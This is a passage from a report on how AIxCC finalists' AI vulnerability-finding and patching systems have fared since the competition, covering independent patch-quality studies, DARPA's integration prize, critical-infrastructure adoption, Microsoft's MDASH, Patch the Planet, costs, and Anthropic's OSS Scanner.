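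Team Atlanta also tried to reduce the errors by having an AI agent, the selector, choose the patch most likely to be correct from 3 to 10 candidates. The candidates came from several patching agents and had all passed the automatic checks. On bugs where at least one candidate was wrong, the selector did better than any patching agent alone for almost every number of candidates, and tied with the best agent at 7 and 8. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost proportionally without reliably improving the result. Selection cannot help when every candidate is wrong, so it reduces the need for human review but does not remove it. Team Atlanta has since built the selector and the patching agents into OSS-CRS.

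#### An independent test of three finalists

*PatchBench* is more directly useful to someone choosing a patcher, because Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested the top three AIxCC systems and had not built any of them. They moved 213 old vulnerabilities from 32 C and C++ projects into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines, so that a model could not simply recall the published fix. They kept only bugs whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Each patch had to stop related crashes as well as the original one, give the same output as a correct patch on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

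| System | Stopped the original crash | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% |

The bugs were deliberately harder than average, so these rates should not be taken as typical. The finalists' systems ran with recent models, and Atlantis had up to $20 per bug against $5 for the others, but a general coding agent still did better than all three. Shen and colleagues think Atlantis is held back by fixed procedures its makers wrote to compensate for weaker models. On 23.5% of the tasks, Buttercup's search component failed to find the relevant code, so the system produced no patch. An operator may well get better results by using a finalist's system to find bugs and a current coding agent to patch them.

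Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and for 67 of the 213 bugs, none of the 11 agents tested produced a successful patch. Better checking would catch more bad patches. Without comparing outputs on harmless inputs with those of a correct patch, the test would have reported an average success rate 8.1 percentage points higher. In real use there is no correct patch to compare with, but an operator can compare the patched program with the unpatched one and have a person review any differences, some of which will be intentional because a proper fix may change what the program does.

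#### The 1Password study

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the password-manager company 1Password, found still lower success rates, though it did not test any AIxCC system. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including flaws in the Linux kernel and Chrome. They chose bugs whose real fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

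Of the remaining patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour. The other 53.9% left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both. The rate of clean fixes was 15% when prompts included deliberately false information about the bug and 31% when they included only correct information, so misleading prompts explain only part of the poor result.

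These numbers are not comparable with Team Atlanta's 20–40%, which covers only patches that had already passed automatic checks. 1Password counted all the attempts it analysed and deliberately chose difficult bugs. The two models also did much of the grading, with people reviewing their disagreements. 1Password has acknowledged criticism that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. Even so, an operator should not expect success on simple memory errors to carry over to flaws that run through several parts of a program.

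### Human review and OpenSSF

Reviewing patches takes much more effort than generating them. When Zhang and colleagues tested a simple patching agent on vulnerabilities from the final, they spent about $222 on language models and one person-week checking the results. A maintainer who already receives several reports a day is unlikely to have that much time.

OpenSSF is trying to relieve maintainers of some of this work. With OSTIF, it offers people who help check vulnerability reports and proposed patches before they reach a project, whom Woeste calls "human connectors". Diecks cites the 630-patch review as evidence that a person must stay involved. Neither Woeste nor Diecks says how many reports these reviewers have handled, and both describe the work mainly as a goal.

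The finalist teams also meet in OpenSSF's Cyber Reasoning Systems Special Interest Group, usually every two weeks. They show one another the bugs they have reported and discuss how projects responded. The advice to open an issue before sending a patch came from one of these meetings. OpenSSF also arranged for a kernel maintainer to advise 42-b3yond-6ug.

OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, and has accepted a third tool whose transfer was still incomplete when Woeste wrote. Hosting places the tools under a neutral organization and lets outsiders contribute, but it does not certify the tools' findings. For teams that have to check findings themselves, OpenSSF (2026) announced on 9 November a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI.

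## The integration prize and adoption in critical infrastructure and industry

At the final in August 2025, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the seven finalists a further $1.4 million for applying their systems to real software. Descriptions of this integration prize differed from the start. DARPA said the money was for integrating AIxCC technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure, such as power, water and health care. ARPA-H's *AI Cyber Challenge showcases AI’s Power to secure America’s hospitals* added that this included hospital systems. The news site CyberScoop reported that teams would have to demonstrate deployment in critical infrastructure, a much harder test. In the end the prize mostly rewarded finding bugs in widely used software, and teams could take part without a power company or hospital as a partner.

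### What the prize paid for

The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described the prize's terms and results in May 2026. Teams proposed important open-source packages to examine, and DARPA reviewed the proposals and tracked how the teams worked with each project's maintainers. Each team could win up to $200,000 in total and, reportedly, up to $10,000 for each project. DARPA had awarded $830,000, or 59% of the money, when the prize closed in March 2026. The prize total by then was 83 vulnerabilities, spread over more than 30 projects, some of them open-source and some commercial. Among these projects were Linux, Android, the data store Redis and the database engine SQLite.

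These figures are hard to reconcile. If each project could earn at most $10,000, 35 projects would have cost DARPA no more than $350,000. The cap may instead have applied to each team separately, so that two teams working on Linux could each earn $10,000. DARPA would then have made at least 83 awards, with an average of two or more teams paid per project. That is possible, but it implies a lot of duplicated effort.

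A simpler explanation is that the cap applied to each vulnerability, since $830,000 divided by 83 is exactly $10,000. A team would then have reached its $200,000 limit after 20 vulnerabilities. This is a guess, because DARPA and ARPA-H announced the prize without stating any caps and do not appear to have published its rules since. In any case, at least five of the seven teams must have received money, because four teams could have earned at most $800,000 in total.

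Some of the 83 vulnerabilities in the prize total are almost certainly also in the teams' own tallies. FuzzingBrain's count of 62 dates from February 2026, while the prize was still open. The tallies of FuzzingBrain, Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug add up to 109, so they must include bugs outside the prize total or count some bugs twice. Outsiders cannot work out a combined figure without a public list of the 83, and adding the prize total to the tallies would overstate it.

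Cybersecurity Dive also does not give the number of fixes. DARPA presumably has it, since it followed the teams' dealings with maintainers. Until DARPA publishes it, the prize is good evidence that several teams could use their technology outside the competition, but weaker evidence that users are safer.

### Critical-infrastructure operators

DARPA has briefed several sector coordinating councils, the bodies through which US infrastructure industries work with the government on security. Its programme manager, Andrew Carney, spoke to the health care council. DARPA has also introduced the teams to individual operators and their suppliers. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said these introductions had "varying degrees of success".

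By May 2026 Theori had signed vulnerability-hunting agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the biggest obstacle was getting permission, even from interested organisations. Others did not understand how the systems would work in their environment, or thought their own security staff were sufficient. Theori has not said what the agreements have produced.

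Another likely obstacle is that many operators do not have the source code of their equipment. A water utility may own a pump controller, but the manufacturer holds the code and build files that a CRS needs. The manufacturer is therefore usually better placed to use a CRS, and the operator's role is to demand fixes and install them.

Carney sees great value for such organisations in the systems' ability to validate patches, and says that it takes up much of the conversations with them. Many run customised equipment that is difficult to test updates on, if it can be updated at all. But Team Atlanta's review found that a patch can pass such checks and still be wrong, so a hospital would still have to test the patched device under the conditions in which it is used.

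Carney also argues that operators benefit without taking part, because suppliers build open-source packages into their devices. The bugs Team Atlanta found in U-Boot are an example. An operator benefits only after the supplier adopts the corrected version and the operator installs the update. No published figures show how often suppliers have adopted an AIxCC team's fix or how often operators have installed one.

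#### Medical devices

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the biggest success so far is Trail of Bits' work with the US Department of Health and Human Services, ARPA-H's parent department. The company works with health-care providers and their suppliers to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown, its principal security engineer, said the project had fixed many vulnerabilities, though the article does not give a number or name any devices.

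Buttercup could not do this job because it needs source code. Medical-device firmware, the device's built-in software, typically comes as binary code, the machine instructions produced by compilation. Binary code is harder for language models to read because it looks much less like ordinary language. Trail of Bits therefore built an entirely new system, and Brown described the binary problem as still unsolved. The project is evidence that experience from AIxCC can help a critical sector, but it provides little evidence of how the published version of Buttercup would perform there.

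### Products and programmes with AIxCC roots

Much of what has reached industry consists of the finalists' people and methods. The clearest reuse of released code is in OSS-CRS, which now contains bug-finding components from all seven finalists. Georgia Tech describes it as a sandbox project of OpenSSF, the foundation's category for early-stage work. For the other descendants there is less evidence of shared code:

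| Product or programme | Link to AIxCC | Reuse of released code |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-CRS | Team Atlanta began it | Yes, from all seven finalists |
| Xint | Theori built it | Unclear; Xint is a commercial product |
| Medical-device project | Trail of Bits runs it | Probably little; the system is new |
| MDASH | Several Team Atlanta members work on it | None reported; Microsoft credits ideas and lessons |
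| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits runs it with OpenAI | None reported |

An organisation that downloads Atlantis does not get MDASH, and MDASH's results are not evidence about Atlantis.

#### Xint

Theori sells its current system, Xint, and contracts with businesses to examine their products. It also runs Xint on open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports, without giving totals, that Xint has found vulnerabilities in Redis, the databases Postgres and MariaDB, Python, Linux and XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems.

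All the teams had to change their systems after the competition. A contest system could send data to a scoring program, but customers need reports that a person can read. The systems also have to handle less uniform inputs and find real flaws instead of planted ones. Some of these improvements are now in commercial products. Theori no longer updates RoboDuck, so its users will not receive whatever the company has since added to Xint.

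Trail of Bits chose not to sell Buttercup. Trent Brunson, its director of research and development, said that doing so would "fundamentally" change the company, which mainly uses the technology on open-source packages.

#### Microsoft's MDASH

Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, joined Microsoft with several other members after the final. The company's scanner, codenamed MDASH, looks for vulnerabilities in a code repository and proposes fixes. In the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*, Kim said that AIxCC had influenced all the group's work there, "even like at the idea level and lessons level". The team's work in the competition was expensive, using more than 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge) on a single OpenAI model.

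Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes how MDASH works. The system indexes the code and uses past changes to work out where an attacker might get in. More than 100 specialised AI agents then look for suspected flaws, and further agents argue for and against each one. MDASH merges duplicates and, where the type of bug allows, constructs an input that triggers the flaw. According to Kim, each specialised agent looks for one kind of bug because an agent looking for every kind gets distracted. Even so, a general-purpose model finds more than half of the bugs, mostly shallow ones.

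One of the arguing agents plays a defensive software developer who may answer that the behaviour is documented and intended. Woeste suggested something similar after the Apache POI findings, and other systems could copy the idea without Microsoft's code.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that its engineers had used MDASH to find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. It presented all 16 as part of that month's security update, but in the same announcement it dated the fixes for two of them to April. Microsoft owns the code, employs the people who repair it and sends updates to users itself, advantages that the AIxCC teams lack when they report to volunteers.

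MDASH also reproduced 88.45% of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a public benchmark drawn from OSS-Fuzz projects. But the test supplied a description of each vulnerability, so the score does not measure how many MDASH would find unaided. At the time, Microsoft was using MDASH internally and testing it with a few customers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* that Microsoft opened a preview to selected US government agencies and partners in September.

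Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub then tried MDASH on other people's software. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), names the projects as AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

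This checking took about two days per project, and each project had an average of 16 or 17 reports. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of those fixes were in official releases. An ImageMagick maintainer said it had previously taken 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. The pilot suggests that a few days of expert work can save maintainers a good deal of time, but Microsoft paid for that work, and most projects have no such sponsor.

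#### Patch the Planet

In June 2026 Trail of Bits and OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, which sends security engineers to help open-source projects. The engineers look for flaws with OpenAI's models and its coding tool, Codex, and check every finding by hand before reporting it. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), projects also receive ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for OpenAI's models, and maintainers decide which patches to accept.

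Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week its engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl and Python. They submitted 64 pull requests, 37 of which maintainers had merged, and opened 51 public issues, 19 of which were already closed with a fix. These totals are not vulnerability counts, because some pull requests added tests or features and the totals exclude many security reports sent privately.

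The methods would be familiar to an AIxCC team. In less than a day, one of OpenAI's models built a fuzzing setup for a C library, with sanitizers and harnesses for about a dozen entry points. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. Neither company mentions Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system that came second in the final. Less than a year after that final, Trail of Bits was running a large open-source campaign with a general coding tool and a lab's newest model.

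### Are the finalists' tools cheaper?

Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that the finalists' open-source tools were "far cheaper" than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Brunson said that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on tokens without realising it and get only uninformative bugs. Theori and Trail of Bits stood to benefit from this comparison, and the article gives no cost per bug for their systems.

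The claim is plausible up to a point. Fuzzers and conventional analysis tools can do part of a CRS's work at little cost, and Kim says that having a language model read every piece of source code is extremely expensive. Buttercup and OSS-CRS also let users set a spending limit, which addresses Brunson's complaint about unexpected bills. But most of the finalists' systems rely on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so users still pay for tokens even though the CRS is free to download.

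For comparison, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported in November that one run of the company's automated pipeline validated 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that could give a local user greater privileges, and generated patches for them. The model use cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*, puts this at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability and notes that OpenAI had not released the model.

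The OSS-CRS trial spent at most $40 to $57 on models per bug, depending on which count is right. That seems more than 20 times cheaper, but the two figures measure different things:

- **What counts as a bug.** OpenAI counted only one serious kind of vulnerability. The OSS-CRS trial counted any new bug, and by the later count only one was of high severity.
- **How hard the search was.** The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, while the largest project in the trial had under 2 million. A search that stops at $50 may also find mostly the easiest bugs, and the next ones could cost far more.
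- **Which costs are included.** Both figures leave out the people who check and report findings. The trial's figure also omits the computers that ran the fuzzers. OpenAI's is based on the price of a model that outsiders could not buy.

The AIxCC final's $152 figure is a cost per successful task, not per bug, so it doesn't help here. The prize apparently paid $10,000 per vulnerability, but that was a reward and may have had little relation to the cost of the work.

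A fair test would give a finalist's system and a general agent the same code and budget, then count the fixes that maintainers accept. Shen and colleagues came closest with their patching test, in which Codex beat Atlantis on a smaller budget. No equally good comparison exists for finding bugs, so the May 2026 claim remains unproven.

#### A free scanner from Anthropic

The price argument is now much weaker for some maintainers. In October 2026 Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, which periodically scans enrolled open-source projects for free. Maintainers whose projects qualify do not need to install a CRS, write a harness or buy tokens.

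The maintainer does have to check the results. Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had managed to review about 6,000, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OSS Scanner avoids this queue by sending reports to maintainers without human review. According to Stenberg, curl's first delivery contained 23 ordinary bugs besides the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the project had not yet analysed the bugs two weeks later. He also says someone else would probably have found and reported the vulnerabilities if curl had not enrolled.

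Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. Like OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic looks for established open-source projects that matter to security, and it usually turns away new projects and forks (separately developed copies). A medical-device maker with private code would not qualify. That company, or a small project that Anthropic does not accept, could still reasonably run a CRS on its own machines if it has staff to check the findings.

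#### How many reports become fixes

Anthropic also reports vulnerabilities to projects that have not enrolled. On 22 May 2026, around the time of the finalists' cost claim, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 projects and 97 known patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share known to be patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of vulnerabilities without a known patch tripled.

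| Programme and date | Reported | Fixed | Human check before reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%), all released | 1,862 by outside security firms; 3,225 sent without that check |
| MDASH pilot, 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55 (56%), of which 14 released | All |
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | 62 | 36 (58%) | Not stated |

Anthropic's reported patch rate is far lower than those of MDASH and FuzzingBrain, but it counts only vulnerabilities whose fixes maintainers have released. By that standard, the MDASH pilot's rate is 14%, close to Anthropic's 12%. The MDASH reports may also be more recent on average, so their rate could rise quickly as the six projects publish new versions. FuzzingBrain does not report how many of its fixes are in releases.

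Anthropic adds that a released patch may not be widely installed. The work helps operators of critical infrastructure only if they install the patch, and none of these programmes measures whether they do.
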